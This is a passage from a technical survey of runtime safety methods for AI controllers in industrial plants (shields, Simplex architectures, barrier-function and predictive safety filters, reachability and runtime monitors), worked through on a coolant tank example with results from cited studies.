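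On the coarsest grid for the converter, sampling two points per dimension produced a shield that passed the test. With three or four points, the algorithm found additional transitions and concluded that even the starting state was unsafe, so the first shield existed only because the sampling had missed some transitions. On finer grids, the algorithm found a shield whether it sampled two, three or four points.

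An absolute guarantee was possible for a simpler system, a bouncing ball that the agent has to keep in motion. The reachability tool JuliaReach calculated sets that contain every possible transition, so the resulting shield is safe by construction. Computing this shield took 41 hours, compared with 19 minutes for a sampled shield on the same grid. The two shields allowed mostly the same actions, so the main benefit of the extra computing time was the guarantee.

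### Plant models learned during operation

If nobody has a good model of the plant, one can be learned from the AI's operating data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts the next state and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The estimated uncertainty is larger where the plant has seldom operated and data are scarce.

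Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the AI acted once and a simple backup controller then took over. The prediction is a series of regions that should contain the true state with very high probability. The shield accepts the action if all these regions are safe and the last one lies inside a set that the state is known never to leave under the backup controller. Otherwise the backup controller acts immediately.

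The proven guarantee is probabilistic. The small risks of the individual steps add up, so 1,000 steps with a risk of 1 in 10,000 each give at least a 90% chance of a completely safe run. For the ten test tasks the proven bounds were between 90 and 99%, but at the end of training the shielded agents had no violations in any of them. The table compares four tasks with a method that only penalises violations, PPO-Lagrangian:

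| Task | Reward with shield | Safe runs | Reward with penalties | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole at a set speed | 30.7 | 100% | 171.0 | 81% |
| Drive up a hill | 91.3 | 100% | 73.2 | 88% |
| Avoid a badly placed obstacle | 22.9 | 100% | 34.2 | 0% |
| Keep to a speed limit | 23.0 | 100% | 22.9 | 0% |

The reward lost to shielding therefore ranged from none to more than 80%. The shield was most restrictive on a simulated hopping robot with 11 state variables, where it intervened at every step. The backup controller alone kept the robot upright. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the constant intervention to the small region in which they could verify that controller.

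Two conditions limit the method's use in a plant. The guarantee applies only once the learned model's uncertainty estimates are accurate, and some violations occurred early in training, before they were. The method also assumes that engineers already have a backup controller and a verified safe region for it. To establish that region, they need some knowledge of the plant's supposedly unknown behaviour, although this can be limited to a small range around normal operation.

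The formulas make each check much cheaper than simulation would. To confirm by random simulation that the risk of one step is below 1 in 100,000, with 99% confidence, the shield would need about 460,000 simulated runs without a failure. (The paper gives 46,000, but by its own formula that number corresponds to a risk of 1 in 10,000.)

### State explosion

The basic algorithm for safety games takes time proportional to the size of the game, and the game grows very quickly. One example tank has 246 states between 60 and 80 °C. If tanks share a limited coolant supply, a shield has to cover every combination of their states, which makes 60,516 combinations for two tanks and 3.7 billion for four. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, current methods can handle billions of states in some cases, but real applications may need far more.

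A finer grid also increases the number of cells. For the bouncing ball, which has only a height and a speed, Brorholt and colleagues needed 900,000 cells at one resolution and 3.6 million at twice that resolution. With ten state variables, doubling the resolution would multiply the number of cells by 1,024.

The most effective remedy is to leave out everything that doesn't affect safety. A shield for the tank needs the temperature and the valve position but not the price of coolant or the production schedule, even though the AI may use both. In 2025 tests on a Pac-Man game, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ignored the coins, whose possible arrangements vastly increase the number of states, and computed the shield from the positions and directions of the player and the ghost. That still left more than 100,000 states. For the tank, a single temperature limit per valve position can also replace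 the whole list of states, because a hotter tank is never safer than a cooler one.

Building a shield takes computation, and so does running it, which the plant has to do at every step. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) studied navigation agents whose shield had to check 1,000 logical formulas before each move. Without the shield, the five best agents had no collisions in 100 random trials, yet a verification tool found situations in which each of them would collide. The shield prevented all collisions in the tests and changed at most 11% of the actions, but it made each run 31 to 40 times slower.

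Corsi and colleagues therefore used a network verifier to find the regions where the agent is provably safe without the shield, and ran the shield only outside them. The shield was then active 29 to 45% of the time, and the slowdown fell to between 13 and 22 times. Verification took about two hours per agent. In a second test, the slowdown fell from about 4.5 times to between 1.5 and 3.6 times, but the guarantee is only probabilistic because the team saved time by identifying the safe regions through sampling instead of formal verification.

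This approach reduces the resources needed to run a shield, but it doesn't reduce the state explosion in computing one. Ordinary shields also have the advantage of not depending on the AI they supervise. With this approach, the safe regions are specific to one network, so engineers have to repeat the verification whenever they retrain it.

*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) describes shields that need no table of states and run as programs only a few lines long. The shield for a small drone, for example, calculates the command of a simple, verified controller and compares it with the neural network's command. If the two differ by more than 0.59, the drone receives the simple controller's command. An earlier method evaluated a fourth-degree polynomial at every step to decide whether to intervene. Across eight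 simulated control systems, the new shields reduced the time overhead by a factor of 2.2 and memory use by a factor of 3.9, and the older shields intervened 1.5 times as often on average. The new shields corrected every unsafe command in the tests. The safety proof still requires a mathematical model of the system.

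## Safety filters and backup controllers

A shield computed on a grid suits the example tank, but for a plant with ten continuous quantities the grid would have far too many cells. Safety filters don't need a list of states. Some describe the safe region with a formula. Others check whether the plant could still get to safety after each command the AI proposes. If it could not, the filter either switches to a backup controller or changes the command just enough to make it safe.

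The methods differ when, for example, the tank is at 78 °C, the valve is at 0.2 and the AI proposes 0.1. With the valve at 0.1, the worst disturbance would take the tank to 80 °C. In the next minute the valve could open only to 0.3, and the tank could reach 81 °C. Every sound filter must reject the AI's command, but the replacement command depends on the filter.

### The Simplex architecture

Simplex was already about 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) described it as a software architecture for process control. Its original purpose was to let engineers upgrade the software of a running system safely, according to Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*. It has an advanced controller that nobody has verified (here the AI), a simple backup controller that engineers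 have verified, and a switching rule. The recoverable region *S* contains states from which the backup controller provably keeps the requirement satisfied for ever. In each control cycle, the switching rule calculates every state that the AI's command *a* could lead to, and then sends

- *a*, if all these states lie in *S*
- the backup controller's command *b*, otherwise

The tank's backup rule is to open the valve at full speed, and the rule's recoverable region is the tank's whole safe set. At 80 °C with the valve at 0.1, the tank would be outside that set, so the switching rule rejects the AI's command of 0.1 and sends the backup command of 0.4. As with a shield, the guarantee holds for any AI as long as the assumptions about the plant hold.

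Maderbacher and colleagues tested the method on a simulation of two connected water tanks. Neither could hold more than 0.8 metres of water, and whenever the level in the second fell below 0.12 metres, it had to return to 0.3 metres within 30 time units. One advanced controller kept the inflow high. The tanks filled up, and control then switched rapidly between the two controllers. Engineers call this chattering, and it can wear out valves and pumps.

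A recoverable region that is too small also causes unnecessary switches. Maderbacher and colleagues therefore start with a small proven region and try to extend it during operation whenever the AI proposes an action that would leave it. For a simulated racing car, the initial region took about 20 minutes to compute, an extra proof took less than a second, and an ordinary switching decision took about 10 milliseconds. Each proof covered a small neighbourhood of the new state. When the team made these neighbourhoods four times as wide, the car needed 803 extensions instead of 2,945 over 15,000 cycles. But more of the attempted proofs failed, so the backup controller took over 268 times instead of 123.

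### A backup plan checked on the spot

For nonlinear plants, there is no direct recipe for a verified backup controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need for one. Their version treats both controllers as black boxes and verifies only the decision module between them, which always keeps a safe plan in storage. Each cycle has four steps:

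1. The AI proposes a command.
2. The backup controller adds further commands to make a complete plan.
3. The decision module checks that the plant would stay safe if it followed this plan and then repeated the last command for ever, whatever the disturbances.
4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored one. The plant then receives the next command of the stored plan.

Suppose a minute ago the module stored the plan 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 for the tank and sent the first value, 0.2, to the valve. The AI now proposes 0.1, and the best plan starting with that value is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5. This plan fails the check because the tank could reach 81 °C, so the module sends the stored 0.4 instead. It also sends 0.4 if the AI crashes, the backup controller produces nonsense or the check takes too long.

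The safety proof is a short induction. The module starts with a permanently safe plan and only ever replaces it with another, so every command it sends belongs to a permanently safe plan. Mehmood and colleagues also proved that the AI stays in control throughout if a permanently safe plan still exists after each of its commands, the backup controller always finds such a plan, and the module accepts every valid plan. In a simulation of 15 aircraft crossing a circle, the neural-network controllers caused a collision without the decision module, but with it the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet (about 460 metres) apart.

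### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function *h* resembles the barrier certificates described earlier, but with the sign reversed, so a positive value is the margin left before the edge of the safe region. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, limit how much of this margin the plant may lose in one step:

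*h*(next) ≥ (1 − *s*) *h*(now)

The engineer chooses *s* between 0 and 1. Among the commands that meet the condition, the filter sends the one closest to the AI's proposal. In continuous time, the condition becomes d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*), where *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. If the command enters the plant's equations linearly, finding the closest command that meets it is usually a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

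Suppose for now that the tank's valve can jump to any position at once, and let *h* = 80 − *T*. At 78 °C the margin is 2 degrees. With *s* = 0.5, at least one degree must remain after the worst disturbance, so the next temperature may be at most 79 °C:

78 + 2 − 5*u* + 0.5 ≤ 79

*u* must therefore be at least 0.3, so the filter raises the proposed 0.1 to 0.3. It would leave a proposal of 0.35 unchanged.

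The value of *s* determines how early the filter acts. With *s* = 1 it would accept the 0.1, because the tank could reach 80 °C but not pass it. If there is no disturbance and the AI always runs the tank as hot as the filter allows, the tank settles at 79.5 °C with *s* = 1, at 79 °C with *s* = 0.5 and at 75 °C with *s* = 0.1. A smaller *s* therefore uses more coolant, but it also slows the tank's approach to the limit.

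This barrier fails once the valve's speed limit returns, because it does not account for the valve's position. At 79 °C with the valve shut, the margin is one degree. With *s* = 0.5, the rule requires an opening of at least 0.4, but the valve can reach only 0.2, and the tank can get to 80.5 °C. With *s* = 1, the filter itself can bring the tank into such a state. It allows a shut valve at 77.5 °C, after which the tank can reach 80 °C with the valve still shut, and 81.5 °C a minute later.

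With *s* = 0.5, the filter acts early enough for this tank if the tank starts in its safe set and the valve opens at full speed whenever it can't open as far as the rule demands. But the barrier's proof doesn't show this, because it assumes that every state with a positive margin has a permitted command that meets the condition. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) discusses barriers for plants in which the command affects the limited quantity only indirectly, and notes that less restrictive settings also make the filter more short-sighted.

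The remedy is a barrier that includes the valve, such as the tank's earlier barrier certificate with its sign reversed:

*h*(*T*, *u*) = the smallest of 80 − *T*, 78.5 + 5*u* − *T* and 78 + 10*u* − *T*

At 78 °C with the valve at 0.2, this margin is 1.5 degrees. With *s* = 0.5, the filter must preserve 0.75 degrees, so it raises the AI's valve setting from 0.1 to 0.275, which the valve can reach.

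As *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the main difficulty is finding a valid barrier for a plant with limited inputs, rather than using it. Wabersich and colleagues at Bosch offer a general method for linear plants with convex constraints. They take any convex safe set that contains the normal operating point and measure the margin by how far the set could shrink before it no longer contained the state. For a chain of five pendulums with ten state variables, they computed such a set in about a second, while a classical method for finding the largest possible set had not finished after 24 hours.

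They also tested the filter on a real electric motor, which needs a new command every 150 microseconds. The team solved the optimisation problem in advance for all cases, so the motor's computer only stores a table of 127 regions with a simple formula for each. A decision takes at most 28 microseconds. Lower values of *s* made the filter act earlier and more smoothly, as expected from the theory. The test is better evidence that the filter is fast than that it would scale to a chemical plant, because the motor model has only two state variables and most chemical plants are nonlinear.

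### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter needs no formula for the whole safe region. It searches for a plan that starts as close as possible to the AI's command and ends somewhere known to be safe. In the basic version by Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, the filter solves this problem at every step:

minimise |*u*₀ − *u*(AI)|, subject to

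- *x*₀ is the plant's present state, and *x*ᵢ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ)
- every state *x*ᵢ and every command *u*ᵢ stays within its limits
- the last state, *x*ₙ, lies in the terminal safe set

The filter sends only the first command, *u*₀, and solves the problem again at the next step. The terminal safe set can be small and simple, because the plant only has to be able to reach it within *n* steps.

For the tank, the terminal set can consist of all states at or below 80 °C with the valve at least half open, because the temperature cannot rise from there if the valve stays where it is. The following results assume the worst disturbance every minute. With three-minute plans, the filter changes the AI's valve setting from 0.1 to 0.2. It plans settings of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which give temperatures of at most 79.5, 80 and 79.5 °C. With two-minute plans, it has to send 0.3, because the valve must be half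 open a minute later. With one-minute plans, it finds no solution.

A safety filter that plans further ahead interferes less, but the computer has more to calculate. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, give the example of a vehicle that can brake at 5 metres per second squared. If each plan lasts 1.5 seconds and must end at a standstill, the vehicle may never go faster than 7.5 metres per second, however far away the obstacle is. They add that for nonlinear plants it is hard to guarantee that the solver always finishes in time.

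Real plants also deviate from their predicted behaviour. Wabersich and Zeilinger's full method tightens the limits along the plan so that the true state stays within them with a chosen probability. For the tank, planning for the highest disturbance is again enough.

### When the solver finds no answer

A filter is recursively feasible if a solution at one step guarantees that a solution exists at the next. The terminal safe set makes this possible. In the tank example, the filter sends the first valve setting in its plan, 0.2, and a minute later the temperature is at most 79.5 °C. The remaining settings, 0.4 and then 0.6, still work, and holding the valve at 0.6 for another minute completes a new three-minute plan. The solver may find a better plan, but this one is always available as long as the model and the disturbance bound are correct.

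This argument fails without the terminal condition. A filter that only required the next reading to be at or below 80 °C would accept the AI's 0.1, and could find no safe command a minute later. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a simulated electric vehicle. The vehicle's filter looked a short way ahead and picked the permitted steering command closest to the AI's. When the vehicle started far from its path, the filter intervened often but did not always keep it inside the permitted corridor.

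Even a good safety filter sometimes cannot find a full plan. This can happen in Wabersich and Zeilinger's design because they allow terminal sets that the plant may leave again under the local controller, as long as it stays within its limits. Their filter then looks for a shorter plan that ends when the last full plan would have ended. After that time, the local controller takes over until the filter can find a full plan again.

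If the solver runs out of time, the plant can follow the stored plan, as in black-box Simplex. The plan has to be in memory before the solver starts, and a separate timer has to trigger the switch. If no solution exists because a disturbance exceeded the bound, the stored plan is no longer proven safe either. The tank's controller can then only open the valve at full speed and rely on the safety instrumented system.

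### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the largest possible safe set directly. Like shield synthesis, it treats control as a game against the disturbance, but it calculates a number for each state instead of a yes or no. This value *V*(*x*) is the smallest margin the plant will ever have if the controller plays perfectly and the disturbance is as bad as possible. If *ℓ*(*x*) is the present margin, then in discrete time

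*V*(*x*) = the smaller of *ℓ*(*x*) and maxᵤ min_w *V*(*f*(*x*, *u*, *w*))

The algorithm starts with *V* = *ℓ* and applies this formula to every state until the values stop changing. In continuous time the formula becomes a differential equation, which gives the method its name. The safe set consists of all states where *V* is at least zero.

For the tank, *V* is the barrier that includes the valve. At 78 °C with the valve at 0.2, *V* is 1.5, so the tank can be kept at least 1.5 degrees from the limit even in the worst case. A filter that picks the closest safe command, meaning one that leaves *V* non-negative, changes the AI's 0.1 to 0.2.

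The computer normally has to store *V* on a grid. A grid with 100 values per variable needs 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) puts the limit at six continuous variables. Hess and colleagues add that the grid introduces numerical errors, which a strict proof would have to bound.

For larger systems, researchers train a neural network to approximate *V*, but this gives up the guarantee. In simulated robot tasks with more than 40 measured quantities, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* found that such a filter greatly reduced violations during training but did not eliminate them. A filter that simulated each action and checked that the vehicle could still stop afterwards did eliminate them. *FAITH* (2026) ran a learned filter on a real humanoid robot with 29 joints, where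 it kept the robot from falling onto protected objects. Its learned controller has no formal guarantee, and the hardware trials produced no safety statistics.

### How the methods compare

The table shows what each method needs and which command it sends in the tank when the AI proposes 0.1:

| Method | Sends | Engineers must find beforehand | Work at each step | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
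| Simplex | 0.4 | A verified backup controller and its recoverable region | A look one cycle ahead | Abrupt switching |
| Barrier function, *s* = 0.5 | 0.275 | A barrier that allows for the actuators' limits | A small optimisation problem | Valid barriers are hard to find |
| Predictive filter, three-minute plans | 0.2 | A terminal safe set | A search for a whole plan | Computing time |
| Hamilton-Jacobi | 0.2 | The value of every state on a grid | A look-up | About six variables |

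Simplex interferes most in this example, but it is the easiest to adopt in a plant that already has a trustworthy simple controller. Predictive filters suit plants with more variables, especially slow plants, because a computer with a minute for each decision can solve a much larger problem than one with 150 microseconds. Wabersich and colleagues needed about 6 milliseconds to solve a problem with an 80-step plan for a six-variable vehicle model.

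All four methods rely on a plant model. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains a filter by trial and error and tests it in simulations that include four connected tanks. The filter needs no model, but proving that the plant stays safe still requires a description of how the plant responds to commands. Hess and colleagues also warn that certifying a safe set can take as much effort as validating the controller it protects. That weakens one of the main arguments for filters, although engineers do not have to repeat the work each time they retrain the AI.

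### Violations, interventions and lost savings

The evidence from process and building control comes mostly from simulation. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) tests a standard learning algorithm, without a safety filter, on a simulated reactor modelled on a real accident. The reactor must stay below 480 kelvin (207 °C), because above that a second reaction becomes significant. On a real reactor, exceeding the limit even once could be disastrous. Each violation ended the training run and added a penalty of 100,000, but the algorithm still broke the limit at least once in each of two trials. The trial with more violations ended with the better controller.

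In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026), an AI cut heating costs by 54.9% in simulation by preheating when electricity was cheap. When the building also had to keep within energy-use limits that help the electricity grid, the AI alone sometimes broke them. A safety filter made it comply with minimal loss of performance. However, the new limits caused rooms to be outside their comfortable temperature range more often. The filter enforced the grid limits, so its success doesn't show that the rooms were comfortable.

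A filter, like a clamp, can hide how unsafe the AI is. The more often the filter corrects the AI, the more the plant's safety depends on the filter's assumptions. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026), which deals with heating and ventilation in buildings, recommends reporting violations before and after the filter's corrections, and testing the AI with the protection switched off. For a plant, the test without protection should be run in a simulator.

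Looking further ahead can also increase interventions. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, used reachability analysis to decide when a simulated robot should switch to a backup controller that steers around obstacles. When they tripled the look-ahead from 10 to 30 steps, the share of time under the backup rose from 27% to 32% and the robot took longer to finish. The enclosures around its possible positions had grown, so the check raised more false alarms. Yang and colleagues assumed that the backup controller was safe.

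### Plants that cannot simply stop

The tank's backup controller has to keep cooling it, because the tank goes on heating itself. If the main controller fails with the valve at 0.3, the temperature rises by about half a degree a minute. The backup therefore needs power, coolant and a working valve. A backup is easier to choose for the many vehicles that can stop and wait for help.

Opening the valve and leaving it open satisfies the 80 °C limit, but many plants also have a lower limit. If the tank's liquid solidifies below 60 °C, no fixed opening is permanently safe. Even at 0.4, disturbances in the same direction could take the tank from 70 °C to either limit in 20 minutes, so the backup has to keep measuring the temperature and adjusting the valve. The one-unit controller from the section on neural networks does this. Once the temperature is between 74 and 76 °C and the valve is between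 0.3 and 0.5, it keeps the temperature in that range for ever. Those states can serve as the terminal safe set.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes backup controllers that fly an aircraft in safe circles or put a spacecraft into a safe orbit. It also describes systems with several backups, such as one for avoiding mid-air collisions that considers nine manoeuvres. A plant could similarly choose between adding coolant, reducing feed and emptying the vessel, as long as at least one of them is provably safe at every moment.

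In practice, the backup is often the old control system, as in the Darmstadt heating network and Luo and colleagues' cooling trials. That keeps the plant running, but it doesn't provide Simplex's guarantee unless someone proves that the old rules are safe.

### The cost of frequent trips

How long the backup stays in control matters as much as how often it acts. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the plant is safe, from latched ones, which wait for a separate condition, such as a fixed time or an operator's approval. Suppose the tank is at 79 °C with the valve at 0.4 when the backup takes over, and there are no disturbances. An unlatched backup opens the valve to 0.6 for a minute, and the tank cools by one degree. A backup latched for ten minutes cools it to 52 °C. Even if the valve then closes as fast as it can, the tank spends about 24 minutes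 below 75 °C. If the product forms only above that temperature, one such takeover an hour would cut production by 40%.

Unlatched switching avoids most of this loss but can cause chattering. Barrier functions and predictive filters make smaller corrections, so they often avoid having to trade one problem for the other. A plant with Simplex can let the backup run for a few minutes at a time, or set the AI's target a degree or two below the temperature at which the backup takes over.

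Frequent trips also tempt people to disable the protection. The best-documented case is the system that keeps F-16 fighter jets from hitting the ground, in service since 2014. One pilot told researchers that a single false intervention would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. They had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and concluded that the system should wait until at most 1.5 seconds remained for a recovery. In May 2016 the system saved a student pilot who had fainted in a turn.

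Plant operators may also be tempted to bypass a filter that keeps stopping production for no visible reason. Even a provably sound filter gives no protection once bypassed, so engineers have good reason to develop a more precise model or a larger safe set, even if the proof doesn't require it.

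## Detecting that a guarantee no longer applies

A filter's protection can fail even if nobody bypasses the filter. Its safety proof assumes that the plant model is accurate, disturbances stay within a bound, sensor readings are correct and valves work, and any of these assumptions can become false while the plant is running. A runtime monitor can detect such a failure only if it affects the measurements, and the alarm helps only if that effect appears early enough.

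For the example tank, the basic check is the comparison with the equation described earlier. After each minute the monitor calculates the residual, the part of the temperature change that the model does not explain:

residual = *T* (now) − *T* (a minute ago) − 2 + 5*u*

A residual outside the disturbance bound of ±0.5 contradicts the assumptions.

### When the alarm comes too late

Suppose the disturbance rises to 1.0 when the valve is shut and the tank is at 78 °C, the highest temperature from which the proof guarantees recovery if the valve starts shut. The backup controller opens the valve at full speed, and the next readings are 80, 81, 81 and 80 °C. The first of these is the first sign that the model no longer holds, because under the model it could be at most 79.5 °C. By then the valve is only a fifth open, and if the disturbance persists, the tank will reach 81 °C whatever the controller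 does.

If the tank had started at 77 °C, the readings would have been 79, 80 and 80 °C, so a reserve of 1 °C in the safe set would have been enough. The reserve has to be larger if the AI is still in control when the disturbance rises. With a reserve of 1 °C, the AI is allowed to keep the valve shut at 74.5 °C, because the model predicts that the tank will reach at most 77 °C. With a disturbance of 1.0, the tank reaches 77.5 °C, and then 79.5 and 80.5 °C even though the backup has taken over. A reserve of 1.5 °C is needed to cover the minute before the backup takes over.

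Computing the safe set for a bound of 1.0 but keeping the alarm at 0.5 restricts the AI less than the uniform reserve of 1.5 °C. The temperature limit is then 77 °C with the valve shut, 79 °C at an opening of 0.2 and 80 °C from 0.4 upwards. With no disturbance, the AI can hold the tank at 79 °C, compared with 78 °C under the uniform reserve. A residual of 0.7 now triggers an alarm while the proof still holds.

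*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on learned control of mobile networks, says that people often confuse states within the limit with states from which the backup can still recover. *RISK* (2026) looks for alarms that come too late in industrial control systems by comparing the time of detection with the time when recovery is complete. Recovery counts as infeasible if the limit it should protect is broken between those two times, and as unsafe if the recovery itself breaks another limit. If the tank's liquid solidified below 60 °C, leaving the valve fully open would be unsafe in this sense.

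Whether an alarm is early enough also depends on what the backup can do. *RESCUE* (2026) examined 66 failed runs of a robot controlled by a neural network. A scripted recovery could have saved 33 of them, but the alarm often came too late for it to work. Another 32 could not have been saved by either of the two responses tested, so an earlier alarm would have helped in those runs only with a better response.

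The sampling rate limits how fast a monitor can be. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026) proves a simple bound for a violation that persists:

delay ≤ time the violation must last to become visible + gap between samples + reporting time

In the tank, the first two terms are a minute each. If the disturbance jumps from 0 to 1.0 halfway between two readings, the next residual is 0.5, which is within the bound. The following residual, a minute and a half after the jump, is 1.0.

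### What different failures look like

Wear is hard to detect because it starts small. Suppose deposits reduce the coolant's effect from 5*u* to 4*u*. At the usual valve opening of 0.4, this adds 0.4 to the residual, which stays within the bound if there is no other disturbance. At 0.6, it adds 0.6 and triggers the alarm at the next reading. The fault therefore tends to go undetected until the tank needs strong cooling. A worn tank that starts at 78 °C with the valve shut can reach 80.7 °C. A new feedstock that heats the tank by 2.3 degrees a minute instead of 2 adds 0.3 to every residual, so it can also go undetected.

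Many small residuals together can reveal drift that no single residual would show. But a monitor that repeats an ordinary statistical test every minute will sooner or later raise a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) limits this risk with an e-process, which grows and shrinks like a gambler's capital. For the tank, the monitor could start with a capital of 1 and multiply it by (1 + residual) every minute. If the expected disturbance is never above zero, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If deposits make every residual 0.4, it passes 20 after nine minutes. The tank's safety proof allows disturbances that are all positive, so an alarm at 20 warns of drift but doesn't refute the proof.

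The residual check cannot detect a thermometer that always reads three degrees low, because the error cancels when the monitor subtracts one reading from the next. An error that appears suddenly causes one residual of about −3, but one that grows by 0.05 degrees a minute reaches three degrees in an hour without changing any residual by more than 0.05. Detecting this slow drift requires another measurement, such as a second thermometer. If both thermometers are normally accurate to 0.2 degrees, the monitor would detect the drift within about 16 minutes, unless both drift together.

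A slow valve can look exactly like a large disturbance. If the valve opens by 0.1 a minute instead of 0.2, the worst permitted disturbance raises the tank from 78 °C to 80 °C in the first minute and eventually to 83 °C. A monitor that assumes the valve moved as commanded calculates a residual of 1.0 after the first minute. A position sensor on the valve shows the cause, possibly within seconds if the monitor reads it often enough. But if the valve hardly moves in normal operation, the sensor can't measure its speed, so operators have to test it, for instance by moving it briefly while the tank is cool.

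Rules such as "the valve must report its new position within ten seconds" can involve several controllers from different manufacturers. *A Framework for Runtime Safety of Industrial Control Systems Through Runtime Verification* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that checks such timing rules from outside the controllers. It reads the signals through OPC UA, a standard for exchanging industrial data, and can send corrections.

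An attacker who controls the thermometer's signal can hide that a tank is overheating. The attacker calculates how a tank at 75 °C would respond to each command and reports those temperatures, so every residual looks normal for as long as the attack lasts. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* makes the general point that two different courses of events can produce identical readings. No monitor, however fast, can distinguish them using only those readings, so a monitor needs at least one signal that the attacker cannot reach.

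*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends writing down each monitored assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the alarm. It also advises watching for gradual signs, such as a safety filter that intervenes increasingly often. Monitors can also fail, for example because of stale data, wrong thresholds or so many alarms that nobody responds.

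### Monitors derived from a verified model

It is easy to miss a condition when writing a monitor by hand. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive the conditions from the verified model itself. Their example is a water tank with level *x* and maximum level *m*. The controller picks a flow *f* between −1 (draining) and 1 (filling) litre per second, at most *p* seconds after its last decision. The monitor compares two successive measurements, where *t* is the time since the last decision:

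- −1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/*p*
- *x* (new) = *x* + *f t*
- 0 ≤ *t* ≤ *p*, and neither level is negative

If all the conditions hold, the tank's behaviour is consistent with the model, and the safety proof covers that step. If any condition fails, a verified fallback takes over.

Mitsch and Platzer explain why two simpler monitors would be unsafe. One that checks only whether the tank has overflowed reacts after the accident. One that checks the invariant from the safety proof also reacts too late, because once the invariant fails, the proof no longer guarantees that the controller can keep the tank safe. It is also easy to choose the wrong conditions to check. For example, the model sets its clock to zero after each decision, which suggests the condition *t* = 0, but the clock has been running since then and is no longer at zero.

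Mitsch and Platzer therefore use a theorem prover to turn the model into arithmetic conditions and prove that meeting them implies compliance with the model. This works automatically for models whose equations have a suitable solution. The prover does the difficult calculations before installation, so the running monitor only has to insert numbers into the conditions.

The method produces three kinds of monitor. A model monitor checks whether the last step fits the model, as the residual check does for the example tank. A controller monitor checks a proposed command before the equipment carries it out, much like a shield. A prediction monitor checks whether the plant would still satisfy the invariant at the next decision if it deviated from the model by up to a stated amount.

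The model can allow for known equipment errors, which would constantly trigger the fallback if the conditions were exact. Suppose the water tank's maximum is 10 litres, its level is 9 litres and decisions are at most two seconds apart. With perfect equipment, the controller may add up to 0.5 litres per second. If the level reading can be wrong by 0.2 litres, the flow can be 10% higher than commanded and the clock can run 5% slow, the limit falls to about 0.35 litres per second. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to plants whose sensors show only part of the state.

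A prediction monitor predicts only as far as the next decision. This is enough for a water tank whose flow can change at once, but not for the example tank, whose valve is slow. If a deviation can last, engineers have to compute the safe set with the larger bound. Mitsch and Platzer stress that some bound is always necessary, because a plant that may deviate without limit can do anything between two measurements.

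### Rechecking a certificate while the plant runs

A neural network can learn a barrier certificate, but proving that it holds for every possible state may take too long. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) check the certificate only for states the plant may soon reach.

At each step, the monitor calculates a region containing every state the plant could reach within a chosen time, whatever the controller does within its limits. If the region contains no unsafe state, the plant can continue. Otherwise, the monitor searches for the certificate's boundary between the present state and the unsafe one. The certificate is a ReLU network, which is linear wherever the same units are active, so the monitor can check the boundary piece by piece with simple inequalities. If a piece the plant could reach fails this check, the monitor triggers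 a fallback.

The timing has to allow for how long the check takes. If observations are *e* seconds apart and the fallback needs *h* seconds' notice, the monitor must check 2*e* + *h* seconds ahead and finish within *e* seconds. In the example tank, readings come every minute and the backup needs two minutes to stop the temperature rising, so the monitor must check four minutes ahead.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulation of one satellite approaching another. An attempt to verify a certificate with eight layers of 16 units for all states had not finished after two hours. The monitor needed less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, while the controller acted every 100 milliseconds. In runs from 323 random starting states, the monitor found faults in this certificate in 5 runs when looking 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when looking 20 seconds ahead. An incorrect certificate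 can thus be good enough for many short stretches of operation.

The proof requires every check to finish on time, so the average computing time is not enough to show that the monitor meets its deadline. Checks take longest near the certificate's boundary, which is also where Henzinger and colleagues warn that a fallback may come too late. The monitor predicts the reachable region from the plant model, so it can catch a wrong certificate. But if the tank's valve has become slower than the model assumes, the predicted region is wrong.

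### Bounds from recorded runs

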